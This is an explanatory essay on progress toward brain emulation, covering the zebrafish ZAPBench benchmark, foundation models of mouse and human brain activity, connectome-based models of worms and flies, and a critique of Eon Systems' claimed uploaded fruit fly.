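In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that neuroscientists should change what they mean by understanding a brain. Jain leads Google's connectomics team, Lichtman is a biologist at Harvard, and both worked on ZAPBench. Evolution, they say, has filled nervous systems with accidents and improvised fixes, so a simple explanation may never be available. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm for decades and still can't connect its genes, wiring and behaviour in one account. They would instead judge understanding by whether a model can do three things:

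1. Simulate a circuit's activity under varied conditions, given its connectome and physiological details such as the strength of its synapses.

2. Predict what happens after a perturbation, such as silencing particular neurons, cutting connections or changing the strength of synapses.

3. Generate artificial connectomes that are statistically, and perhaps even functionally, indistinguishable from real ones.

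ZAPBench covers part of the simulation test, though its early entries don't use wiring data. It doesn't test whether a model can predict the effects of silencing or exciting chosen neurons, because nobody did either during the recording. That is a serious gap for emulation, since a model can predict the activity of an undisturbed brain well just by learning which neurons tend to be active together.

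Generating connectomes matters less for emulating an individual, because a modeller would have to scan that individual's actual wiring anyway. A program could also learn to produce realistic wiring without modelling activity. It would need many connectomes to learn from, but only one exists for a whole vertebrate brain, and it is still a draft.

Jain and Lichtman accept that wiring alone is not enough. They suggest that programs could infer some of the missing numbers, such as synaptic strengths, from tissue in which researchers have measured both wiring and activity. Fish Fire&Wire provides both measurements.

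### The comparison with CASP

ZAPBench has a fixed task and a single public score, which the virtual cell contests struggled to achieve. Unlike CASP, it isn't a blind test, because the test data is public. Except for the taxis condition, the test data also comes from the same stretches of recording as the training data.

AlphaFold also learned from many different proteins, whereas ZAPBench contains recordings from one fish. Its 71,721 traces are far from independent, since they come from one brain over the same two hours. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on it to be less accurate on other zebrafish, whose brains aren't wired identically.

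Data from more fish may not be enough to solve this. Such data did not improve the video model. Duan and colleagues found that training POCO on several sessions at once raised its score from 0.466 to 0.525 in one set of zebrafish recordings, but only from 0.433 to 0.440 in another. (These scores are for 512 signals that summarise the brain's activity, not for single neurons.) In artificial brains, they found that training on several individuals at once helped more when the individuals had almost the same wiring. Perhaps real fish differ too much for a model to combine their data without information about each one's wiring.

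Weather forecasting partly supports the idea of training on a single brain, because there is only one atmosphere and GraphCast learned from it very well. Someone emulating a particular brain also needs a good model of that brain more than an average one. But GraphCast had decades of weather to learn from, while ZAPBench has two hours of activity. Phototoxicity, the damage that bright light does to living cells, limits how long a recording can last. Researchers will also need examples from many brains to predict a new brain's activity from its wiring.

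More may come from *Danionella*, another tiny transparent fish. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that Janelia plans to triple its space for fish and raise the number of scientists working on the species from about 10 to 100 or more. Gerry Rubin, Janelia's founding director, called this "a big, risky bet".

A separate problem is that the calcium recording is too slow to show the order in which connected neurons spike. The microscope images each neuron about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slowly to follow the fastest spiking in zebrafish, and the team placed GCaMP in the nucleus, which slows the signal further. A slow signal also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the next value is usually close to the last one. Duan and colleagues found that copying the last value was hard to beat over short periods. ZAPBench scores predictions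 of calcium activity, so a model could get a perfect score without simulating spikes at all.

A model that predicts activity accurately could also be wrong about what causes it, as the most accurate forecaster was for the simulated fish. Under the definitions used for emulation, such a model would be a simulation rather than an emulation, however low its error.

The benchmark paper concedes many of these points and answers some of them. The team put GCaMP in the nucleus partly because this makes crowded cells easier to separate and to match with the wiring map. They started with models built only for accuracy, but the rules allow any kind, including detailed biological ones. The paper also treats prediction as a basic test of understanding in any science, and it's hard to see how a faithful copy of a brain could fail that test if given the right inputs.

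The connectome offers the best available test of whether a model has learned something about how the brain works. If a model built on the fish's real wiring forecasts the taxis condition well, and models without the wiring don't, that would be good evidence that it has. Perturbation experiments would be a stronger check, but researchers would have to do them in other fish, because this one's brain has been cut into slices.

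## Models trained on recordings from mouse and human brains

ZAPBench contains two hours of brain activity from one fish. Laboratories that study mice and people have far more data, and since 2025 several have used it to train foundation models. Most of these models take a video as input and predict how the brain of a mouse or person watching it will respond.

Some researchers building these models compare their work to AlphaFold. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta write that neuroscience is moving from small, isolated studies to unified models trained on pooled data, as structural biology did.

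### One model for many mice

MICrONS, the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, also produced the best-known model of this kind. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The mice were on a treadmill with their heads held still, and they watched videos while a microscope measured calcium signals six or seven times a second.

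The network has four parts:

1. The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out which part of the video reaches the mouse's eye, and from what angle.

2. The modulation module takes the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert it is.

3. The core turns the video into a set of visual features, such as edges moving in a particular direction. It is by far the largest part, and all the mice share it.

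4. The readout predicts each neuron's activity from the core's features at one point in the visual field.

In outline, the readout for a neuron is

r(t) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(x, y, t)

where φₖ(x, y, t) is the strength of feature k at the point (x, y) at time t, and wₖ is how strongly the neuron responds to that feature. The network learns a location and 512 weights for every neuron. A neuron that prefers upward-moving edges in the top left of the visual field would have a location there and large weights on the features that detect such edges.

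The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then froze it. For each new mouse, they fitted only the other three parts. This can work because, as The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains, the collective patterns of activity in a population of neurons are similar across individuals, and researchers can recover them from completely different subsets of the neurons.

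### Tests on new animals and new images

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same clip, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every recording exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore divided each model's correlation with the recordings by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.6, the model scores 0.67.

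In four new mice, models with the shared core passed a median score of 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of training data per mouse, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with images unlike anything in the training videos, including flashing dots, visual noise and drifting striped patches. On the striped patches, models with the shared core passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video. Models trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

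These results are more encouraging than those on ZAPBench's held-out condition, where the best model lost its advantage after the first step. The model also got many details of single neurons right. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for lines at a particular angle, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

A stricter test is to check a model's predictions in the same animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a method for doing this, called an inception loop. Researchers record a mouse's neurons, train a model on the recordings, use the model to design new images, and then show these images to the mouse while recording the same neurons. They record the responses to the new images only after training the model, so it can't have learned them.

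### Clues about cell types and wiring

Wang and colleagues then applied the shared core to the MICrONS mouse, whose brain other researchers had sliced and mapped after the recordings. Each neuron's 512 weights summarise what it responds to, and the team tested whether they also indicate what kind of neuron it is. A simple classifier used the weights to identify which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy (25% by chance), and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (9% by chance). The weights therefore contain some anatomical information, but a modeller using them this way would misidentify the cell type of most neurons.

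*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* also used the model to find a rule about wiring. It compared connected pairs of neurons with pairs whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other but formed no synapse. Neurons with similar weights were more likely to connect, even across different layers and areas. Among pairs whose branches came that close, neurons with nearby preferred locations in the visual field were generally no more likely to form a synapse.

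This rule describes an average tendency, so it can't replace a wiring map. It is even less informative about connection strength. The correlation between synapse size and how similarly the two neurons respond was 0.032, so similarity explains about 0.1% of the variation in size.

### What brain scanners measure in people

Calcium imaging in mice requires an added gene and a window in the skull, so researchers can't use it on healthy volunteers. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use energy, and several seconds later the blood supply to that part of the brain increases. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the faint magnetic fields that neurons' electrical currents produce outside the head. It is much faster but locates the activity poorly.

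Sanders, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, reports the psychologist Silvia Bunge's estimates that an fMRI voxel averages over about 600,000 neurons in a standard hospital scanner and should average over around 850 in Berkeley's experimental NexGen 7T scanner.

| Method | What it measures | Neurons per measured point | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging (mouse) | Light from a calcium-sensitive protein | 1 | Several images a second |
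| Standard hospital fMRI | Blood oxygen | about 600,000 | Seconds |
| NexGen 7T fMRI | Blood oxygen | about 850 | Seconds |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | At least tens of thousands | Milliseconds |

Most 7-tesla scanners have lower resolution than Berkeley's. Their voxels are often about a millimetre across, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons.

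### TRIBE v2

Meta announced its model of the human brain in March 2026, in *Introducing TRIBE v2*. The model takes a film, podcast or text and predicts the fMRI scan of someone watching or listening. Three existing AI models extract features from the words, sound and pictures. Another network combines 100 seconds of these features, and a final layer fitted to each person predicts brain activity from the result.

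The data totals more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model on 452 hours from only 25 of them, and used the other 695 to test whether it worked on people who weren't in the training data. With no further training, TRIBE v2 predicted a group's average response better than most individual members' scans did. In the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice that of the median person's scans.

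An average across people is easier to predict than a single person's scan, which is noisy and partly peculiar to that person. But the average is the wrong target for emulating an individual. The team also adapted the model to individuals, using at most an hour of each person's data, and it then scored two to four times as high as a simple linear model trained on that person alone.

The researchers also repeated classic experiments on the model. When they gave it flashing pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted higher activity in the regions known to respond to each. A laboratory could use such predictions to decide which experiments to run on volunteers.

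However, TRIBE v2 can't predict what individual neurons do. It divides the surface of the cortex into 20,484 points. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each point represents nearly 800,000 of them. If half of those neurons fell silent and the other half doubled their activity, their average activity would stay the same.

### Stanford's plan for 14,000 hours

Stanford University announced a much larger effort in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to scan roughly 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours over five years, using 7-tesla fMRI and MEG. The investor Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are paying for it, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

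Meta is also funding new 7-tesla scans at Columbia, Western University and the University of Glasgow, according to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026).

Stanford's project would collect about 31 times as many hours of brain recordings as Meta used to train TRIBE v2. The increase per person is smaller, since Stanford's volunteers would average 140 hours each, compared with 67 for the four most heavily scanned people in Meta's training data.

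### More recordings, slower gains

Stanford's plan depends on accuracy continuing to rise as researchers collect more data. So far it does, but slowly. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of training data per person:

score = a + b log₂(hours)

Each doubling of the data therefore adds the same amount, b, to the score. The score did not plateau, but going from 70 hours of data to 140 should help only as much as going from 35 to 70 did.

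Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, ran the largest test of this kind on single neurons. They had recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 323 sessions with 73 mice, and trained models to predict one second of activity from different combinations of clues. The table gives the correlations for a model with five million parameters, trained on 8 sessions and on all 323:

| What the model could use | 8 sessions | 323 sessions |
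|---|---|---|
| Past activity | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Past activity and the video | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons and the video | 0.27 | 0.35 |

(These scores aren't corrected for noise, so they aren't comparable with the ones from Wang and colleagues.)

Forty times as much data raised the first score by 0.04. If accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of the data, another 0.04 would take about 13,000 sessions. Larger networks helped up to about 80 million parameters, but going from there to 300 million made almost no difference. Willeke and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by data rather than computing power. They hope that richer data might produce sudden new abilities, as they think happened with language models, though the improvements they measured were gradual.

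Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found a similar pattern in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, which compared more than 600 vision models on eight sets of brain recordings. Training the models on more ordinary images eventually stopped helping, but fitting them to more brain data kept improving their predictions, so better image-recognition software can't make up for missing recordings.

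The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Chen, Wang and Yue (2026), in *iBrain*, pretrained a model on 3,950 hours of voltage recordings from groups of neurons and 3,209 hours of recorded spikes. It consistently outperformed models pretrained on only one of the two. *BrainWideBench* (2026) describes differences between animals and sessions as critical to whether more data helps, which fits the experience with zebrafish. For human recordings, *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites one study in which adding data improved predictions of people's traits from fMRI, and another suggesting that hours per person matter more for identifying what someone is looking at. Emulating a particular person would require hours of recordings from that person.

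Pretraining doesn't always help much, either. *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) tested models of electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, on 36 tasks. The foundation models did only marginally better than models built for a single task.

### The debate over explanation and the body

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debated whether a model that predicts a brain's activity well can also show how the brain produces it, and whether neuroscientists need to model the body as well to find out. Serre and Pavlick had already asked in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) whether foundation models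 would transform brain science.

In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) wrote that neuroscientists now have better atlases, tools and models for understanding the human brain because they could use progress in AI. The work on mice supports this view, because a good predictive model lets researchers try thousands of images in software and then check the most interesting ones in a living animal.

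One reason for doubt is that a model can make accurate predictions for the wrong reasons. The model that forecast the simulated zebrafish most accurately had connected its neurons incorrectly. D'Ascoli and colleagues accept that the "black box" nature of deep networks can hide the basis for their predictions. The wiring rule in mouse cortex is the best example of neuroscientists learning something new from a predictive model, but finding it also required an electron-microscope map. The model measured how similarly two neurons respond, but only the map could show whether they connect.

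*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, makes the case for modelling the body. It discusses three features of animal intelligence: feedback, biomechanics and modularity. Feedback means that an animal's movements change what it senses next. When a mouse turns its head, its brain responds to a new scene. Biomechanics matters because muscles and limbs help control movement. A springy leg can absorb a bump before any signal reaches the brain. Modularity means that partly independent circuits handle different parts of a task.

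Removing running speed and pupil size from Wang and colleagues' model lowered its accuracy by only 2.8%, and removing the correction for the mouse's viewpoint lowered it by 2.3%. These small drops don't show that feedback from a body is unimportant, because the experiment removed most of that feedback. The mice couldn't turn their heads, and nothing they did changed the video. The team lists natural behaviour in freely moving animals among the things still to add. D'Ascoli and colleagues say their model treats the brain as a "passive observer", which they consider a more fundamental limitation than the resolution of its scans.

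A brain emulation could work even if nobody understood it, as long as its parts affected one another the way the brain's parts do. It would also need a real or simulated body, because a brain's outputs are mostly signals to muscles.

### Simulations that could help build an emulation

Deleting one neuron from the model by Wang and colleagues does not change its predictions for the others, because each neuron gets its input from the core, not from other neurons. In a mouse, silencing a neuron can change the activity of the cells it connects to. The model is a simulation because it matches the neurons' outputs without reproducing their causes. TRIBE v2 is also a simulation. Its predictions depend entirely on the stimulus, and it does not take past brain activity as input, whereas a person lying in the dark still thinks and remembers.

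OmniMouse comes a little closer, because it can use some neurons' activity to predict others'. A researcher could set one of those inputs to zero and see how the predictions change. But the model was trained on recordings from animals whose neurons nobody had silenced, so it may have learned only which neurons tend to be active together.

A simulation could still be useful inside a partial emulation. An emulation of a deeper region of a mouse's brain needs realistic signals from the visual cortex, and a model like the one from Wang and colleagues could approximate them. The signals that the deeper region sends back would not affect the model, though, so the approximation would be worse wherever this feedback matters. The model would also supply slow calcium signals instead of spikes.

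A more promising use is to supplement an animal's recordings with predicted responses after it has died. The MICrONS mouse could be scanned only a limited number of times, and each scan gave an average of 42 minutes of training data. With the shared core, researchers could estimate its neurons' responses to hundreds of new clips long after its brain had been sliced. In control experiments on other mice, such estimates gave a more accurate measure of how similarly two neurons respond than direct recordings of six clips shown ten times each. Modellers could fit an emulation to the predicted responses, but they would have to test it on real recordings, because otherwise it could score well by reproducing errors in the predictions.

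### How the models fit the five conditions

Models of this kind meet two of the conditions fairly well. They are useful on their own, since laboratories can use them to plan experiments. Their field also has contests that use agreed scores and test models on recordings the organisers hold back. An earlier version of TRIBE v2 came first among 263 teams in the 2025 Algonauts challenge, in which teams predict people's responses to films. In the Sensorium contest for mouse visual cortex, OmniMouse scored 0.33 on the 2023 test, compared with 0.29 for that year's winner. Different contests use different scores, but dividing a score by the noise ceiling at least defines a perfect result.

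Predicting brain activity is a less uniform task than predicting protein structure. Every mouse has its own set of neurons, so a model can't predict a new animal's activity until someone has recorded from that animal. Human scans avoid this problem because software can align everyone's cortex to the same 20,484 points, but each point averages over an enormous number of neurons. The recordings also have to be compatible. The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* credits shared data standards with making the first brain foundation models possible.

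These models are trained on many recordings but few independent examples. OmniMouse's 2.3 million neurons came from 73 mice, nearly all of them looking at a screen, and all of TRIBE v2's training scans came from 25 people. Recording more neurons in the same animals during the same kinds of film does not add information in proportion to the number of neurons.

The scores in mice show that a video contains enough information to predict a good part of the visual cortex's response. It contains much less information about activity that depends on memories or plans. An emulation has to calculate activity from the brain's structure, but none of these models takes a wiring map as input.

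## From wiring diagram to working model in the worm and the fly

Researchers have complete wiring maps for the roundworm and the fruit fly, so they can try to predict a brain's activity from its wiring, much as AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. This can work only if the wiring largely determines the activity.

A connectome doesn't specify the strength or sign of each synapse, how easily each neuron fires, or how quickly it responds. Researchers can guess these values, estimate them by training a network, or measure them in living animals.

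### Forty years with the worm's connectome

Biologists published a map of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in 1986. The map had gaps, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* criticises early attempts to fill them by assuming that a few mapped neurons were typical of the rest. Researchers now have maps of several worms and can find the same neurons in every animal, with much the same connections, but nobody has built a faithful emulation.

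A shortage of recordings is part of the reason. Schons reports that the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons, because the head swings nearly twice its own width every second and the body twists into shapes that no current software can track.

BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is the most advanced model of the whole animal. It connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards food. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm. A realistic crawl is weak evidence that the simulated neurons behave like real ones, since many different networks could produce the same movement.

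### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A more direct test is to stimulate a neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this across the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons can be stimulated with light and glow when active. They aimed a laser at one neuron for a fraction of a second, watched the others for 30 seconds, and moved on to the next. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

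In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond than neurons several steps apart, but in a large share of the directly connected pairs, the second neuron reliably showed no response.

Synapse counts alone can't predict these responses, because a signal can also reach a neuron through intermediate cells. The team therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts for the strengths and gene activity to decide which connections excite and which inhibit. They scored the simulation with

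R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a measured response, ŷ is the predicted one and ȳ is the average of all the measured responses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0, even after the team rescaled its predictions to fit as well as possible.

The guessed strengths might have been the problem, so the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, allowing only connections that were in the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

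Neuropeptides, rather than synapses, carry some of the signals. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. But all three responded strongly when the team stimulated RID, and they have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, and some of these signals arrive in less than a second.

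The experiment has its own weaknesses. The engineered worms crawled at no more than a fifth of normal speed, so their nervous systems may not have been working normally. The simulation also relied on timing assumptions that could be wrong. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may act more slowly or weakly in larger brains, because they have to drift from cell to cell.

### Fitting the worm's wiring to experiments

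A later model gives a more favourable view of the wiring. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a simple network fitted to recordings of stimulated worms. In outline, its equation is

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

Here x(t) is a list of every neuron's activity at time t, and u(t) is the laser stimulation, which B converts into activity. The table A contains the strength of the connection between each pair of neurons, which is zero unless the connectome has a synapse between them.

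The developers tested the model on animals they had left out of the fitting. Because responses differ between worms, they compared the model's accuracy with how well responses reproduced from one worm to another, and the model did 92% as well. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse. Adding connections that aren't in the connectome brought no improvement, because signals passing through other cells in the model could account for responses between unconnected neurons.

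The mutant worms are still good evidence that neuropeptides carry some signals. The fitted strengths may account for part of the neuropeptides' effect, or these signals may be too few to change the overall score much. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from another group, uses the atlas to check a smaller model of the neurons that control crawling, so the data is becoming a shared test for worm models.

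The connectome determined which parameters the model needed, but their values came from thousands of stimulation experiments. The 92% result therefore doesn't show that researchers can predict a worm's brain activity from its wiring alone. Researchers could combine data from many worms because every worm has the same neurons. Neurons in one mouse don't match those in another one-to-one, so this method would be much harder to use in mice.

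### A fly brain with one free number

Fly modellers have tried using almost nothing but the wiring. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Every neuron follows the same two equations, known as a leaky integrate-and-fire model:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

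Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V_rest is its resting voltage (−52 millivolts), and gᵢ is the input from other neurons, also in millivolts. T (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage follows the input and leaks back to rest, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades.

When neuron j spikes, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds wⱼᵢ to gᵢ:

wⱼᵢ = ±0.275 × (number of synapses from j to i)

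The sign is positive if neuron j excites others and negative if it inhibits them. When vᵢ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron i spikes, and vᵢ returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose neuron j makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron i. One spike from j adds 27.5 millivolts to i's input, but the input fades faster than the voltage responds, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. Neuron i needs a rise of 7 millivolts to spike, so two such spikes arriving together would be enough.

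A trained network had already predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and the team used those predictions to choose the signs. The timings and voltages came from earlier work on flies. The team adjusted only one number, 0.275, which they set so that a strong sugar signal would drive a feeding neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate.

### Feeding and grooming

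MN9 is a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked for the cells that carried the signal to MN9. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9.

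The team then tested new predictions in living flies. Ir94e taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and biologists had thought they might make flies find it attractive. The model predicted that these neurons discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also correctly predicted a grooming response that synapse counts alone would not suggest. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated the grooming neuron, and recordings from flies showed the same. The simulation suggested that inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, though nobody had tested this explanation.

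The team could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right. Most of these predictions came from one experiment, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, and four of those caused some. The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused any movement, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87%. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

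Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed the role of a neuron called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed the role of Usnea, a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides. Changing the 0.275 by 30% made little difference, but when the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

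A simple model can thus follow a signal from a taste neuron to a muscle reasonably well. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent during these tests. Neurons in a living fly are active all the time, and the model can't yet reproduce that activity.

### Learning the unknown numbers from a task

Instead of giving every neuron the same properties, researchers can train the model to do what the real circuit does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections.

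They reduced the number of unknowns by assuming that all neurons of one type share the same resting voltage and response time. The strength of a connection is

w = ± α × N

where N is the number of synapses in the connectome and α is the strength of one synapse. Every connection between the same two types of neuron has the same α. This left 734 numbers to find.

The team trained the model like an ordinary neural network. They showed it video clips and passed its neurons' activity to a small decoding network, which estimated how each part of the image was moving. The decoder received only the activity at a single moment, so it couldn't detect motion itself by comparing images. The software measured the error in the estimate and worked backwards to find how to change each of the 734 numbers to reduce that error. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

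They trained 50 models and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The models' median prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types in which biologists had measured it. The median prediction also correctly identified T4 and T5, the two groups of neurons known to detect the direction of moving edges.

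The team also tried models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters. These predicted preferences for bright or dark quite well, but did badly on the direction of motion. The wiring and signs were therefore nearly enough to predict bright or dark preferences, but predicting direction also required training on the task.

Lappalainen and colleagues therefore needed only a task that the circuit performs, not examples of neurons with known properties. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades, so the team knew what to train the model to do. But biologists don't know the task of every circuit in a fly's brain, and many circuits probably perform several.

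### Different brains behind the same recording

Even with the right wiring and the right task, a model can settle on the wrong numbers. Take two neurons, A and B, and suppose that B's firing rate depends on A's through

r_B = max(0, w r_A − θ)

where w is the strength of the connection and θ is B's threshold. During a recording, A fires steadily at 10 spikes per second and B at 4. A strength of 1 and a threshold of 6 explain this, since 1 × 10 − 6 = 4. So do a strength of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, since 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

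| Firing rate of A | B with w = 1, θ = 6 | B with w = 0.5, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (recorded) | 4 | 4 |
| 20 (stimulated) | 14 | 9 |
| 4 (partly silenced) | 0 | 1 |

Stimulating or partly silencing A can show which pair of numbers is right, but more recording of the same steady activity can't. Recording would have been enough if A's rate had varied by itself. But a real neuron has hundreds of inputs, many of which rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate by recording alone.

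Lappalainen and colleagues found a real case of this problem. Their 50 models had the same wiring and learned the same task, but they made different predictions about a type of neuron called T4c. In one group of models, it responded to upward motion, as it does in flies, and the average task error was 5.297. In another group, it responded to downward motion, and the average error was 5.316. The correct group's error was less than half a per cent lower, which is a weak basis for choosing between opposite predictions.

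But a single measurement could settle it. Keeping only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion also gave the right brightness preferences for two of the neurons that feed into T4c. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar found in a theoretical study, cited in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026), that a connectome often isn't enough to determine a network's activity, but that recordings from a small subset of its neurons can resolve the ambiguity. They worked with artificial networks, so nobody yet knows how many neurons would be enough in a real brain, where the equations are uncertain too.

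Neural activity may be easier to predict from wiring in real brains than in most networks because each neuron connects to only a few of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They trained a copy with the same wiring on the same task, then compared its neurons' activity with the original's. The correlation was 0.85 when the original network had 10% of all possible connections and 0.38 when it had 80%. If the copy also started from rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case.

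### Eon's embodied fly

On 8 March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself, and eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the connections, their synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire equations.

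The figure matches the 91% that a study led by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, reported for its 164 predictions. But those predictions came from a brain model without a body, and most concerned whether activating or silencing a neuron would affect feeding. They don't measure how closely the virtual fly's walking, search for food or behavior over time resembles a real fly's. Launch text carried by Human Progress gives 95% for the bodiless model, which matches the model's score in the 106-neuron experiment alone.

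Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days after the announcement and is much more cautious. It describes a loop that runs every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model calculates a response, a few of its output neurons send commands to the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next.

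| Part of the virtual fly | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Response to taste and dust | The connectome model by Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Commands to turn, walk, groom and eat | A handful of the connectome's output neurons, with the size of their effects chosen by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
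| Body | NeuroMechFly, an existing physical model with 87 joints |

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon compares its shortcut to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but with this shortcut the connectome doesn't produce the walking. By the definitions used for emulation, the path from sugar to the feeding neuron is a rough emulation of one circuit, and the walking is a simulation.

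Bing Wen Brunton, the biologist who later debated Mineault on brain models, responded with what her team called a "digital sphinx". They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. After they trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron signals into leg movements, the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the fly vision model, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might do the same.

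The article says Eon joined the parts with deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and settings chosen by hand. Either way, the controllers can make a virtual fly walk convincingly even if its brain is wrong. The same doubt applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a network with the fly's wiring to control a virtual body. Shiu partly accepts the criticism of Eon's fly. He told The Transmitter that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

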